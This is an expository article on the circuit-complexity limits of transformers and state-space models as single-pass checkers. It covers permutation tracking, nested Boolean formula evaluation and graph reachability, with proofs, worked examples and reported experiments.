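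Barrington noted in his 2019 lecture that the commutator trick fails for four objects, but that some other method of simulating NC1 could conceivably work. Such a method would be a major result. It would show that TC0 contains all of NC1, because TC0 circuits can multiply long lists of permutations of four objects. Any non-solvable group can replace S5, but according to *A Note on Barrington's Theorem*, the program may then be longer than 4^d, with a base that depends on the group.

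The same dividing line applies to systems whose updates aren't always reversible, such as a switch that an instruction sets to "off" whatever its earlier position. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) uses a 1992 theorem that, if TC0 ≠ NC1, a finite-state system is in TC0 exactly when all the groups contained in its updates are solvable. It also proves that log-precision transformers with an idealised form of attention can handle all of these solvable systems. So in principle, a single pass can follow four cups through a list of any length.

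### Shell games, chess games and stories

Tracking the cups in a five-cup shell game is nearly the same problem as the S5 word problem. Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, prove that the problem remains NC1-complete when the input is a video of identical objects. They turn each swap of two neighbouring objects into a short clip in which one passes above the row and the other passes below it. Playing the clips in order performs the whole sequence of swaps. The problem becomes easy if the objects look different, because the last frame shows where each one is.

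A list of chess moves can encode the same problem. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) put a black rook on a8 and black queens on b8, c8, d8 and e8. To swap the pieces on a8 and c8, Black plays a8–a7, c8–c6, a7–c7, c6–a6, c7–c8 and a6–a8, while White moves a piece back and forth between a1 and b1. A rook or a queen could make any of Black's moves, so the moves alone don't show which piece is which. Other swaps work the same way, so a claim that the rook ends on a8 after a series of swaps is a claim about a product in S5.

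This reduction ignores the rule that repeated positions lead to a draw, and it needs moves written as a starting square and a target square. Standard notation also names the type of piece that moves, which may make the position easier to follow.

To pose the problem as a story, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal give five people one coin each, all dimes except Carl's, and let them trade in pairs. Each person is a position, and each sentence such as "Alice and Carl trade coins" is a swap. The wording matters here too, because if the story instead said each time who received the odd coin, the grader could find its owner from the last such sentence and ignore everything before it. Merrill et al. point out that an earlier test of entity tracking used a format that isn't complete for NC1, so good results on that format wouldn't show that a model can follow trades. Swaps of variables in code pose the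 same problem as the coin trades.

### State-space models have the same limit

State-space models are an alternative to transformers that seems made for this task. They read a text from left to right and carry along a state, a list of numbers that they update at every token:

h_i = A_i·h_(i−1) + B_i·x_i

Here x_i is the current token, h_i is the new state, and A_i and B_i are matrices. If A_i could be the matrix that carries out the i-th swap, the state would track the cups exactly. But in S4 (the model, not the group of permutations of four objects), A_i is the same matrix at every step. In Mamba, A_i depends on the token but is diagonal, so it can rescale each number in the state but cannot move one into another's place.

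Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal proved that both models stay within TC0 if they use log precision. Unrolling the update gives a sum with one term for each earlier token j, in which the input from j is multiplied by the matrices A_(j+1) to A_i. TC0 circuits can add up the terms, so it remains to show that they can compute the matrix products. In S4, each product is a power of one fixed-size matrix, and computing such powers was already known to be in TC0. In Mamba, the matrices are diagonal, so each diagonal entry of the product is a product of many ordinary numbers, which TC0 circuits can compute.

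The proof assumes that the unrolled sum gives the same result as the step-by-step update, apart from negligible rounding errors. It doesn't cover recurrent designs with less restricted updates. Some of these, such as the one in *Kalman Linear Attention* (2026), can solve the A5 problem with a fixed number of layers.

To compare the theory with what models learn, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal trained transformers, S4, Mamba and two designs that can succeed according to the theory: an ordinary recurrent network and a version of S4 whose matrix can change freely with the token. They used three groups with 60 elements each, which were A5, A4 × Z5 (solvable but not commutative) and Z60 (addition modulo 60). The models had to give the running product after every element, and the training data always included all 3,600 pairs of elements. For each sequence length, the researchers looked for the smallest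 number of layers that brought accuracy on whole sequences above 90%.

Each element of A4 × Z5 pairs one of the 12 even permutations of four objects with an integer modulo 5. Since all three groups are the same size, differences in difficulty should come from how their elements combine.

The recurrent network and the modified S4 needed only one layer for all three groups, whatever the sequence length. The transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers on A5 as the sequences grew, as the theory predicts. But they also needed more layers on A4 × Z5, which constant-depth threshold circuits can solve. Either these models can't express all the solutions that TC0 allows, or they can but training doesn't find them. Because something other than the circuit limit produces similar growth in depth on A4 × Z5, the growth on A5 is weaker evidence for that limit than it first appears. S4 and Mamba never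 needed more layers than the transformer on the two non-commutative groups, and often needed fewer, so they had a practical advantage despite the same theoretical limit.

### What trained transformers learn to do

Li, Guo and Andreas looked inside trained transformers to find out how they compose permutations. They generated a million sequences of 100 permutations for each of S3 and S5 and trained models to predict the arrangement after every step. Most of their experiments started from Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model with 12 layers.

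A model might compute the result of 100 permutations in several ways. It might apply one permutation per layer, which would take 100 layers. It might use a constant-depth shortcut, which exists for S3. Or it might combine neighbouring stretches of the list, doubling the length covered with each layer, so that seven layers are enough.

To tell these apart, they ran a model on a list of permutations, changed the first one and ran it again. During the second run, they replaced the model's internal vectors at the first t positions of one layer with those from the original run. If this restored the original answer, those positions still held the information that determined it. They also trained simple classifiers to read the current arrangement from the vectors in each layer.

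In both tests, the models behaved as if each layer covered a stretch of the list twice as long as the previous layer did. Li, Guo and Andreas found no evidence of step-by-step simulation or of a full constant-depth shortcut, even for S3. Some models used only this doubling method. Others first worked out whether the final permutation was even or odd, which requires only counting the odd permutations in the list, and then used doubling for the rest. The order of the training data alone could determine which method a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two methods. Pretrained Pythia models tended to use doubling alone, while those that started untrained tended to work out parity first.

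Both kinds of model were almost perfect up to roughly their training length, and then their accuracy dropped steeply. The models with plain doubling were generally more accurate on longer lists. The models that used parity still gave reliable even-or-odd answers at lengths where their answers for the full arrangement were no longer reliable. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) found a related weakness in transformers trained on S5, which learned largely separate solutions for each sequence length. Mamba did so to a lesser extent.

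A grader that relied on parity could reject an answer in which a student skipped one swap, because the claimed arrangement would have the wrong parity, but it would miss the error if the student misread "swap 2 and 5" as "swap 2 and 4", which leaves the parity right. A test set in which most wrong answers come from skipped swaps would make such a grader look much more accurate than it is.

### Tests of large models

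Liu and Lee tested video models on 50 shell games and 50 card games, each with three identical objects and five swaps in about 12 seconds. Guessing gives 33% accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro scored 34%, Gemini 3 Flash 30% and Qwen3-VL-8B 30%, and all the other existing models were also near chance. Most models were almost perfect when nothing moved, but accuracy fell sharply with a single swap.

This weakness did not show in an older benchmark, the Perception Test, where Gemini 3 Pro scored 80% on the cup games. Liu and Lee removed the clips with transparent or distinctive cups and other giveaways, and kept only games with three cups and at least one swap. The model scored 31% on the remaining 65 videos.

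These failures have little to do with TC0. The theorem requires at least five objects and sequences of unbounded length, while the videos had three objects and five swaps. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote out its reasoning, which was often logically sound but described swaps that hadn't happened, so the main problem was perceiving the swaps rather than composing them. Liu and Lee then trained Molmo2, an open video model that can already track objects, to write down the object's coordinates every half second before answering. Training on 300 text-only examples took three minutes and raised Molmo2's accuracy from near chance to 91%.

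Written lists remove the problem of perception. Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, gave models lists of permutations of five items and asked for the final state. Without visible reasoning, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 was right on 3 of 100 lists with two permutations, and it usually copied the last permutation. When it wrote out intermediate steps, it was right on 96 of 100. The model hadn't learned to combine two permutations in a single pass. Circuit depth cannot explain this failure, because there are only 14,400 possible pairs and a small lookup table could hold every answer.

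Lee, who works at the company Attractor Dynamics, also wrote stories in which five people repeatedly swap rooms, and let ten models reason before saying where everyone ended up. With 1,000 swaps, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol placed everyone correctly in all five stories. GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 each did so in four, Grok 4.7 in one, and the other four models in none. The median length of Sonnet's reasoning grew almost in proportion to the number of swaps, from 3,092 tokens for 100 swaps to 27,661 for 1,000.

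*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reports less favourable results on a different set of tasks. Gemini, Claude and GPT models did well when updates only set or overwrote values. Their accuracy fell sharply with length on solvable problems that involve counting in cycles, and came close to zero on the hardest non-solvable ones. As in the A4 × Z5 experiment, models had trouble with both solvable and non-solvable problems, although only the non-solvable ones are believed to lie beyond constant-depth threshold circuits.

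In Lee's most reliable method, the model only listed which two people swapped in each line, and an ordinary program applied the swaps in order. All seven models tested this way at every length got every story right, including four that had failed on all the 1,000-swap stories when they reasoned alone. For Sonnet, the median time per 1,000-swap story fell from 136 seconds to 10, and the average cost fell by 55%. When the format was fixed, a simple text-matching rule could extract the swaps from all 15 stories without a model.

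## Checking the value of a nested Boolean formula

In a list of swaps, every step follows the one before. Rules with exceptions, and exceptions to those exceptions, have a different shape but are just as hard for a single pass. Suppose a company lets someone open a file if they are a member of the project, unless they are suspended or are a contractor whose contract has expired. With M for member, S for suspended, C for contractor and E for expired, the rule is the Boolean formula

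M ∧ ¬(S ∨ (C ∧ E)),

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". Dana is a member and a contractor, is not suspended, and has a contract that is still running. A student claims that Dana cannot open the file. The formula has four levels of nesting, and a checker can work through them from the inside out:

| Level | Subformula | Value for Dana |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C ∧ E | 1 ∧ 0 = 0 |
| 2 | S ∨ (C ∧ E) | 0 ∨ 0 = 0 |
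| 3 | ¬(S ∨ (C ∧ E)) | ¬0 = 1 |
| 4 | M ∧ ¬(S ∨ (C ∧ E)) | 1 ∧ 1 = 1 |

The student is wrong. If Dana's contract expires, E becomes 1 and the value flips at all four levels.

The Boolean formula value problem is to compute the value of a formula of any length, given the values of its variables. Since the answer is a single bit, checking a claimed value is as hard as computing it.

Buss (1987) proved in *The Boolean formula value problem is in ALOGTIME* that evaluating Boolean formulas is complete for NC1 (ALOGTIME is another name for uniform NC1). So unless TC0 = NC1, no log-precision grader can judge formulas of every length correctly in a single pass. Later papers use the theorem to derive limits on particular kinds of models. *Circuit Complexity Bounds for RoPE-based Transformer Architecture* (2024) applies it to transformers with rotary position encoding, a common method of representing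 token positions. *Can Test-time Computation Mitigate Reproduction Bias in Neural Symbolic Regression?* (2025) translates formulas into the task of predicting the last symbol of a mathematical expression.

### Why every NC1 problem reduces to a formula

As with nested majority votes, the proof starts by unfolding an NC1 circuit into a tree of gates with polynomially many leaves. A tree of gates is a formula, so writing the input bits at the leaves gives an instance of the formula value problem with the same answer as the original instance.

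A very shallow circuit has to write out the formula, so it cannot build it piece by piece. Buss, Cook and colleagues (1990), in *An optimal parallel algorithm for formula evaluation*, solve this problem by making every branch of the formula's tree equally deep. A formula of height s then has 2^(s+2) − 3 symbols, including brackets. At height 2, ((a ∧ b) ∨ (c ∧ d)) has 13 symbols, and the seventh is always the top operator. A machine can therefore work out any symbol from its position alone. Barrington's construction translates such formulas into lists of permutations, so the two checking problems are equally hard up to a shallow translation.

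### Rebalancing a lopsided formula

Showing that NC1 circuits can evaluate every formula is harder, because a formula can be almost as deep as it is long. Take

F = x₁ ∧ (x₂ ∨ (x₃ ∧ (x₄ ∨ (x₅ ∧ (x₆ ∨ (x₇ ∧ x₈)))))).

It has seven operators on seven levels. Let G be the inner part x₅ ∧ (x₆ ∨ (x₇ ∧ x₈)). The outer part needs the value of G, but there are only two possible values, so a circuit can prepare for both:

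- If G is 1, the formula becomes F₁ = x₁ ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃).
- If G is 0, it becomes F₀ = x₁ ∧ (x₂ ∨ (x₃ ∧ x₄)).

The circuit computes F₁, F₀ and G at the same time and then selects the right version:

F = (F₁ ∧ G) ∨ (F₀ ∧ ¬G).

No NOT encloses G here, so changing G from 0 to 1 cannot change F from 1 to 0. The shorter version F₀ ∨ (F₁ ∧ G) is therefore enough, and it has five levels instead of seven. Repeating the cuts on the pieces saves much more on long formulas. For a chain of 1,024 variables, each round of cuts halves the length of the pieces and adds two levels, so the result has 20 levels instead of 1,023.

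Every formula has a subformula with roughly one third to two thirds of its symbols, though not always one with exactly half. One can find it by starting at the top operator and repeatedly moving into the larger operand until that operand has at most two thirds of the formula's symbols. The previous subformula had more than two thirds, so its larger operand has at least about one third. The pieces therefore shrink by a constant factor in each round, and the final depth is proportional to log n. Philip Spira proved in 1971 that every formula of size n has an equivalent with logarithmic depth and a size of about n².

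But the circuit must also find the cuts. Finding them directly takes depth log n in each of roughly log n rounds, for a total of log² n. According to Buss and colleagues' history of the problem, Cook and Gupta, and independently Ramachandran, later reduced this to log n · log log n. Buss removed the log log n factor in 1987.

The 1990 version of the proof describes the evaluation as a game. A player called the Pebbler claims that the formula is true and supports this by claiming values for a few of its subformulas. The Challenger disputes one of these claims or repeats the previous challenge, and the Pebbler must then claim values inside the disputed subformula. Eventually the dispute comes down to a single operator whose operands all have claimed values, and it is easy to check whether these are consistent with the value claimed for its result. The Pebbler can win if the formula is true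 by always claiming the correct values, and the Challenger can win if it is false by always disputing the leftmost false claim.

To make the cuts easy to find, Buss and colleagues rewrite the formula so that each operator comes after its operands, with the longer operand first. The players look at a window of this text that halves in every round, and the window itself determines at most four places where the Pebbler may make a claim. Each round can be recorded in 10 bits, and there are at most log₂ n + 1 rounds, so there are at most 1,024·n¹⁰ possible records of a game. A polynomial-size circuit can examine them all in parallel, using OR gates for the Pebbler's choices and AND gates for the Challenger's. *Algorithms for Boolean formula evaluation and for tree-contraction* (Buss, 1993) gives a simpler algorithm that doesn't need to reorder the operands.

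All this effort goes into speed, because evaluating a formula takes very little memory. The 1993 paper shows that an algorithm can evaluate a balanced formula containing only ANDs and ORs by reading it once from left to right, using only about log log n bits. If the left operand of an AND is 0, the AND is 0 and the algorithm can skip the right operand. If the left operand is 1, the AND equals the right operand, so the algorithm can discard the left one. ORs work the same way with 0 and 1 exchanged. Besides the current value, the algorithm only has to store its nesting level and the level at which it can stop skipping. A formula with a million variables has about 20 levels, so each of these two numbers fits in five bits.

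### Fixed nesting is easy

A formula with four levels of two-input operators has at most 16 variables, so a lookup table could hold all the answers. Fixed nesting is interesting only if operators can take any number of operands, as in "all of the following 40 conditions". A constant-depth threshold circuit can handle this too. It matches the brackets, then works outward from the innermost subformulas, evaluating all those at the same level at once, so four levels take four rounds however many conditions the formula has.

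Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer for evaluating circuits needs two layers for each level of the circuit. The position representing a gate uses attention to compute the share of the gate's inputs that are 1, then compares it with the share the gate requires. An AND of 40 conditions requires 40/40, and an OR of 40 requires at least 1/40.

If the nesting can grow without limit, this method eventually needs more layers than are available. Buss's theorem implies that no other method can overcome this limit unless TC0 = NC1. As with the cups, the theorem does not establish a length at which errors must begin.

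### Reusing a result turns a formula into a circuit

In a formula, each intermediate result feeds only one operator. A circuit can name a result and use it many times. Suppose that a hall has 31 switches, x₁ to x₃₁, and that its light is on when an odd number of them are up. One can define this step by step:

- p₂ = (x₁ ∧ ¬x₂) ∨ (¬x₁ ∧ x₂)
- p₃ = (p₂ ∧ ¬x₃) ∨ (¬p₂ ∧ x₃)
- and so on, up to p₃₁.

Each of these 30 short lines uses the previous result twice. Turning them into a single formula requires replacing every name with its definition. Then p₃ contains x₁ four times, p₄ contains it eight times, and p₃₁ contains it 2³⁰ (more than a billion) times.

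A better formula for the 32 switches combines them in pairs, then combines the pairs, and so on. Each switch occurs 32 times, for a total of 1,024 occurrences. Nobody knows how to find such a small formula for circuits in general. The cutting method works on the switches because only one result passes from each line to the next. In other circuits, hundreds of results may cross every possible cut, and preparing for all combinations of k results would take 2^k copies.

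Richard Ladner proved in 1975 that the circuit value problem, which asks for the output of a given circuit on a given input, is complete for P. Merrill and Sabharwal note that this holds even under AC0 reductions. The proof lays out a polynomial-time program's memory at every step and uses a small group of gates to compute each cell from the step before. Because one cell usually affects several cells in the next step, the circuit reuses gate outputs and so is not a formula.

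If a very shallow circuit could translate every circuit into an equivalent formula of polynomial length, then P would equal NC1. A grader working in a single pass cannot check formulas of every length unless TC0 = NC1. The limit is more secure for circuits, which can reuse intermediate results, because a single pass cannot check circuits of every length unless TC0 = P, which would be even more surprising. The same limit applies to straight-line code consisting of Boolean assignments, since such code is a circuit in another notation.

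### Arithmetic expressions and other trees

Nested arithmetic is at least as hard as nested logic. Consider arithmetic modulo a prime such as 7, where the numbers run from 0 to 6 and then start again. The following translation turns any Boolean formula into an arithmetic expression with the same value:

| Boolean | Arithmetic |
|---|---|
| ¬x | 1 − x |
| x ∧ y | x·y |
| x ∨ y | 1 − (1 − x)·(1 − y) |

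The file rule becomes M·(1 − S)·(1 − C·E) after simplification, which equals 1·1·1 = 1 for Dana. Each operator turns into a fixed number of symbols and each operand appears only once, so the expression is a constant factor longer than the formula. A grader that checks claims such as "this expression equals 3 modulo 7" must therefore solve an NC1-hard problem.

The problem is also no harder than NC1. Buss and colleagues extended the cutting method by observing that an expression built from addition and multiplication, with one part replaced by an unknown X, can always be written as B·X + C. Modulo 7, for example, (3 + 2X)·4 equals X + 5. The two numbers B and C therefore describe the effect of the outer expression, however long it is. If the unknown part is itself B′·X + C′, the combination is (B·B′)·X + (B·C′ + C), which two numbers also describe. With division, four numbers are enough. In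 a fixed finite field, each number has a fixed number of bits, so a circuit of fixed size can carry out each step.

The same argument works for any tree whose nodes take values from a fixed finite set, such as the grades A to F. The effect of an outer part is then a table with one entry for each possible value of the missing part.

The table stops being small if the set of values grows with the input. *Pebbles and Branching Programs for Tree Evaluation*, by Cook, McKenzie and colleagues, introduced this version, in which every node has its own function on the numbers 1 to k. They hoped to prove that it cannot be solved in logarithmic memory, which would have separated L from P. Later results point the other way. *Tree Evaluation Is in Space O(log n · log log n)* (Cook and Mertz, 2024) came within a factor of log log n of logarithmic memory. Its algorithm doesn't run in polynomial time, but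 *Polynomial-Time Almost Log-Space Tree Evaluation by Catalytic Pebbling* (Asadi and Cleve, 2026) gives one that does, using O(log^(1+ε) n) bits of memory for any ε > 0. None of this helps with solving the problem in a single pass, since the case k = 2 already includes balanced Boolean formulas and is therefore NC1-hard.

### Prerequisite trees and nested sentences

Liu and colleagues use nested majority votes to model education. A student is ready for a concept after mastering most of its prerequisites, each of which has prerequisites of its own. They also study trees that alternate between "all prerequisites" and "any prerequisite", for which they give a lower bound that needs no unproved assumption. For every t ≥ 2, there is an alternating formula of depth t and linear size that monotone threshold circuits of depth t − 1 need exponential size to compute. A monotone circuit has no NOT gates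 or negative weights, so changing an input from 0 to 1 can never change the output from 1 to 0.

The bound comes from work by Yao in 1989 and by Håstad and Goldmann in 1991. It shows that without negation, removing even one level can require a much larger circuit. This has little bearing on transformers, which use negative weights freely. Liu and colleagues point out that general threshold circuits can compute the same functions at much smaller depth. Each formula also has a fixed depth t, so all of them are in AC0. The bound doesn't show that any of these functions is too hard to compute in a single pass.

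In the experiments, small transformers did no better than the vote-counting baseline. To test whether the models used the tree at all, the experimenters shuffled the votes among the leaves of each test example and kept the original label. This destroyed most of the relevant structure, since an exact evaluator given the shuffled votes matched the original label only 65.8% of the time with 81 voters and 56.4% with 729. Yet the models' accuracy changed by at most 0.3 percentage points, which means they were just counting votes.

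The experimenters then inserted markers into the input to show where each committee ends. The markers alone made almost no difference. Training the model to predict each committee's result at its marker helped a great deal on small trees:

| Voters | Markers only | Markers and committee results | Drop when votes are shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 80.0% | 99.96% | 27.6 points |
| 81 | 75.7% | 99.36% | 32.7 points |
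| 243 | 70.8% | 77.2% | 11.6 points |
| 729 | 68.5% | 68.7% | 0.5 points |

The last column refers to the models trained on committee results. With 729 voters, they predicted those results correctly only 53% of the time and resorted to counting. This could be a limit of the four-layer model or of the training, which used 20,000 examples for each tree size. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and it has no bearing on whether TC0 equals NC1.

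*On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (Wei, 2026) defines structural generalization as the ability to apply a finite set of rules correctly to every possible nesting, including nestings deeper than any in training. This is NC1-hard even for a tiny fragment of English consisting of the words "true" and "false" and the patterns "both … and", "either … or" and "it is not the case that". Replacing each symbol in Dana's formula with its English counterpart gives "both true and it is not the case that either false or both true and false". A very shallow circuit can do this translation.

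This hardness result is unconditional, but it depends on which rules the language has. A language with "and" as its only connective would be easy to evaluate at any depth, since a sentence would be true exactly when it contained no "false". The conclusion that a single pass cannot handle the full fragment assumes TC0 ≠ NC1.

Wei also argues that transformers cannot learn structural generalization even if they write out intermediate steps. The argument relies on a 2026 theorem by Kraus and others about models that learn from short examples and must then handle inputs of every length. In their formal model of learning, with a finite alphabet and standard position encodings, such transformers can succeed only on problems in TC0. So Wei's claim depends on that model of learning as well as on TC0 ≠ NC1. Suitable weights could still exist even if transformers cannot learn them.

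Wei cites existing scores rather than reporting new experiments. The scores are from SLOG, a benchmark in which models translate English sentences with unfamiliar structures into logical notation. Transformers scored 40.6%, while a hybrid system called AM-Parser scored 70.8%. In AM-Parser, a neural network predicts how the words fit together, and a hand-written program then computes the meaning. Wei argues that the comparison is unfair because the program does the NC1-hard part.

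These scores are weak evidence for the theorem. SLOG tests recursion only to depth 12, and as Wei acknowledges, a function in TC0 can get a perfect score on any finite benchmark. It is also an open question which of SLOG's categories are NC1-hard. The transformers may have scored low because training found a shortcut, like the vote-counting in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

### Access rules, eligibility criteria and rubrics

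Many real grading jobs contain a formula of this kind. An access policy grants a permission to members of certain groups, with exceptions. A benefit might go to residents who are over 65 or disabled, unless they already receive another payment that isn't exempt. A proof rubric might require every lemma, and accept a lemma if the student either proves it directly or cites a known theorem and verifies its conditions.

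Such trees are usually wide and shallow. Wei cites a 2007 study by Fred Karlsson to show that recursion in natural language rarely goes deeper than five levels, and adds that people struggle with as few as three when one clause sits in the middle of another. Those figures are for sentences, but the policies and rubrics that people write for each other probably stay in a similar range. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses two layers per level, so it would need about ten layers for five levels. At this depth, a circuit can still evaluate a policy level by level even if the policy defines "trusted staff" once and refers to it in a dozen rules.

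Software-generated rules can be nested much more deeply, for example when a program merges the policies of many departments or adds an exception after every incident. Only these rules come close to the unbounded nesting in Buss's theorem.

With an ordinary rubric, the grader is more likely to misjudge an individual criterion (a leaf of the formula) than to combine the judgments incorrectly. The formula value problem assumes that the value of every variable is known, but it can be hard to tell whether a student verified the conditions of a theorem. Once a model has judged each criterion, a few lines of code can combine the results exactly, however deeply the formula is nested.

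If the model does combine them itself, the shuffling test shows which error to look for. Suppose a rubric requires A, B, and either C or D. A submission that meets A, B and C passes, while one that meets A, C and D fails, although both meet three of the four criteria. A grader that gives both the same verdict may be counting the criteria met instead of evaluating the rule.

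## Checking whether two points in a graph are connected

A web application has eight functions, A to H. Function A receives whatever visitors type into a form, and H runs commands on the database. The documentation lists where each function sends its data:

C→G, F→B, A→D, B→H, G→E, D→F.

A student reviewing the code claims that form data never reaches H. The claim is wrong, because the data goes from A to D, then to F, B and H. A visitor might therefore be able to type in a harmful command.

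A single pass can use all six entries at once, and one parallel step can join neighbouring entries. A→D and D→F give A→F, while F→B and B→H give F→H. The next step can join these two results to give A→H. Joining the entries is the difficult part. Suppose two entries change so that C sends to F and D sends to G. Form data now goes from A to D, then to G, then to E, and stops there, so the student is right. Yet every function still sends and receives as often as before, so a grader that only counts entries for each function cannot tell the two lists apart.

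A graph consists of nodes (here the functions) and edges that join them. How hard it is to find out whether a route exists depends on what kinds of edges the graph may have:

| Problem | Question | Complete for |
|---|---|---|
| Undirected connectivity | All edges are two-way. Does a route join s and t? | L |
| Pointer-following | Each node has at most one outgoing edge. Does following the edges from s lead to t? | L |
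| Path ordering | The nodes form a single chain. Does s come before t? | L |
| Directed reachability | Edges are one-way, and a node may have many. Does a route lead from s to t? | NL |

The student's claim is about pointer-following, since no function sends data to more than one other. Tracking the five cups is also a special case of pointer-following. The graph has a row of five nodes for the start and another row after each swap, with an edge from each position to the position where the swap sends its cup. A list of 500 swaps becomes 2,505 nodes in five separate chains. The red cup ends at the far left if the chain that starts at position 1 in the first row also ends at position 1.

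So no log-precision grader can solve the first three problems in a single pass unless TC0 = L, or the fourth unless TC0 = NL. These limits are at least as secure as the ones for cups and formulas, because either equality would imply TC0 = NC1.

### Why a computation with little memory is a graph

A program can count the yes votes in a list by reading one vote at a time. Its next step depends only on the vote it is reading and on its configuration, which is the contents of its memory and its place in the program and the input. The configuration "at vote 17, 9 yes so far" leads to "at vote 18, 10 yes so far" if vote 17 is a yes, and to "at vote 18, 9 yes so far" if it is a no.

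A program with logarithmic memory has only polynomially many configurations, so they can serve as the nodes of a graph, with an edge from each configuration to the next. The program accepts its input exactly when following the edges from the starting configuration leads to the accepting one. Each edge depends on at most one input bit, so a very shallow circuit can write out the graph. This makes pointer-following hard for L. It is also in L, because a program can follow the edges while storing only the current node and the number of steps taken.

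Cook and McKenzie (1987), in *Problems Complete for Deterministic Logarithmic Space*, credit the basic argument to a 1975 paper by Neil Jones and extend it to two-way edges. They attach a time to every configuration, so that each edge leads from time i to time i + 1 and the graph has no cycles. Then they delete any edge out of the target t and ignore the direction of the rest. Without cycles, each connected piece contains exactly one node with no outgoing edge, and following the edges from anywhere in the piece leads to that node. In t's piece that node is t, so s and t are in the same piece exactly when the original edges lead from s to t.

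The same paper shows that deciding whether two given nodes are connected is complete for L even if the graph has no cycles and consists of just two pieces. Deciding whether a whole cycle-free graph is connected, however, takes only counting, because such a graph is connected exactly when it has one more node than edges.

A program that can guess may have several possible next configurations, so a node in its graph can have several outgoing edges. The program accepts if at least one route leads from the starting configuration to the accepting one, so checking whether it accepts is a directed reachability problem. Conversely, a guessing program can solve directed reachability by guessing a route one node at a time.

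### Two-way edges need less memory

Ordinary search methods solve both connectivity and reachability in linear time, but they record every node visited, which takes far more than logarithmic memory. In 1979 Aleliunas and others found an algorithm that avoids this record when edges are two-way. It takes random steps from s, and with high probability it visits every node connected to s within a polynomial number of steps. It stores only the current node and the number of steps taken.

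A random walk can take exponentially long to reach its target in a graph with one-way edges. In a chain of 50 nodes where every node also has an edge back to the start, the walk reaches the end only after choosing the forward edge about 50 times in a row, which takes around 2^50 attempts.

Reingold (2008), in *Undirected Connectivity in Log-Space*, removed the randomness, which placed undirected connectivity in L. The algorithm first turns each connected part of the graph into an expander, a graph without bottlenecks in which every node is within roughly log n steps of every other. If each node also has at most a constant number of edges, there are only polynomially many routes of that length from s, and a program can try them one after another in logarithmic memory.

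To turn each connected piece of the graph into an expander, Reingold repeats two operations about log n times. The first adds an edge for every route of some fixed length, which creates shortcuts but gives each node too many edges. The second replaces each node with a small cluster of nodes that share its edges, which reduces the number of edges per node. The clusters must be good expanders, or the second operation would undo the first operation's gains. Each round multiplies the graph's size by a constant factor, so the size stays polynomial. The program computes each edge of the new graph when needed, by tracing it back through the rounds, instead of storing the whole graph. Each round adds a constant amount of memory.

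A 2026 result, L = RL = BPL, extended this from connectivity to every problem that small-memory programs can solve with coin tosses. Another result that year showed that NL = UL, but neither result puts directed reachability in L.

### Repeated squaring

The adjacency matrix M of a graph has a row and a column for every node. Its entry M(i, j) is 1 if there is an edge from i to j or if i = j, and 0 otherwise. To square it, set the new entry for i and j to 1 if some node k has M(i, k) = 1 and M(k, j) = 1. The squared matrix then shows which nodes are at most two steps apart. Squaring again covers four steps, then eight. For the original list of eight functions, the rows develop like this:

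| From | Up to 1 step | Up to 2 steps | Up to 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A, D | A, D, F | A, D, F, B, H |
| B | B, H | B, H | B, H |
| C | C, G | C, G, E | C, G, E |
| D | D, F | D, F, B | D, F, B, H |
| E | E | E | E |
| F | F, B | F, B, H | F, B, H |
| G | G, E | G, E | G, E |
| H | H | H | H |

The second squaring adds H to A's row because F is two steps from both A and H.

A shortest route never visits a node twice, so it has at most n − 1 steps, and log₂ n squarings (rounded up) are enough. That means 3 squarings for 8 nodes and 20 for a million. Each squaring takes one level of AND gates, with one gate for every choice of i, k and j, followed by one level of OR gates. The circuit therefore has a depth of about 2·log₂ n if its gates may have any number of inputs.

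With a fixed number r of squarings, the circuit covers only routes of up to 2^r steps. Because the problem is NL-complete, no method can cover all distances in constant depth unless TC0 = NL. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a transformer can carry out all the squarings if its number of layers grows with log n.

### Claims with a path and claims without one

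Suppose the student had written "form data reaches H, by the path A, D, F, B, H". A grader can check this in constant depth by comparing each consecutive pair of nodes with the entries in the list, just as it can check a written record of the red cup's positions. If the path contains an edge that doesn't exist, the grader can reject the argument, but form data may still reach H by another route.

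A grader given only the answer "form data reaches H" has nothing to compare. Checking that answer is as hard as finding it, as with the cups and formulas, and the same is true of "form data never reaches H".

The student can also give evidence that no route exists. For the changed list, the student could write that form data reaches only A, D, G and E. The grader checks that this set contains A but not H, and that no edge leads out of it. Any route from A to H would have to leave the set, so passing these checks proves that there is no route, even if the set includes nodes that A cannot reach.

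This evidence takes one bit per node, which is more than a guessing program with logarithmic memory can store, so for a long time it was unclear whether such a program could confirm that no route exists. Immerman's *Nondeterministic Space is Closed Under Complementation* showed that it can, and Róbert Szelepcsényi independently showed the same in 1987. According to the course notes *Nondeterministic Space is Closed Under Complement*, Szelepcsényi was an undergraduate who solved the problem from a list of starred problems.

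The method, inductive counting, replaces the set with its size. Let mᵢ be the number of nodes within i steps of A, so that m₀ = 1. Once the program knows mᵢ, it finds mᵢ₊₁ by testing each node v in turn:

1. It goes through all the nodes u, guesses which of them are within i steps of A, and guesses a route to confirm each one.
2. If it has confirmed fewer than mᵢ nodes, it has missed some, and it gives up on this series of guesses.
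3. Otherwise it has seen every node within i steps. It counts v if v is one of them or has an edge from one of them.

In the changed list, the counts are 1, 2, 3, 4 and then 4 again. The program finally guesses four different nodes other than H and confirms a route from A to each. Since A reaches only four nodes, H isn't among them. The program needs just a few counters and pointers, so deciding that no route exists is also in NL, and is NL-complete.

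### Imports, untrusted data and retracted lemmas

The eight functions are a small case of a common security problem, checking whether data from an untrusted source can reach a sensitive operation. Real functions send data to many places, so the general problem is directed reachability. If a report gives only the reassuring answer, "no path found", the grader has to do the entire search to check it. The report is much easier to check if it also lists every function the data can reach.

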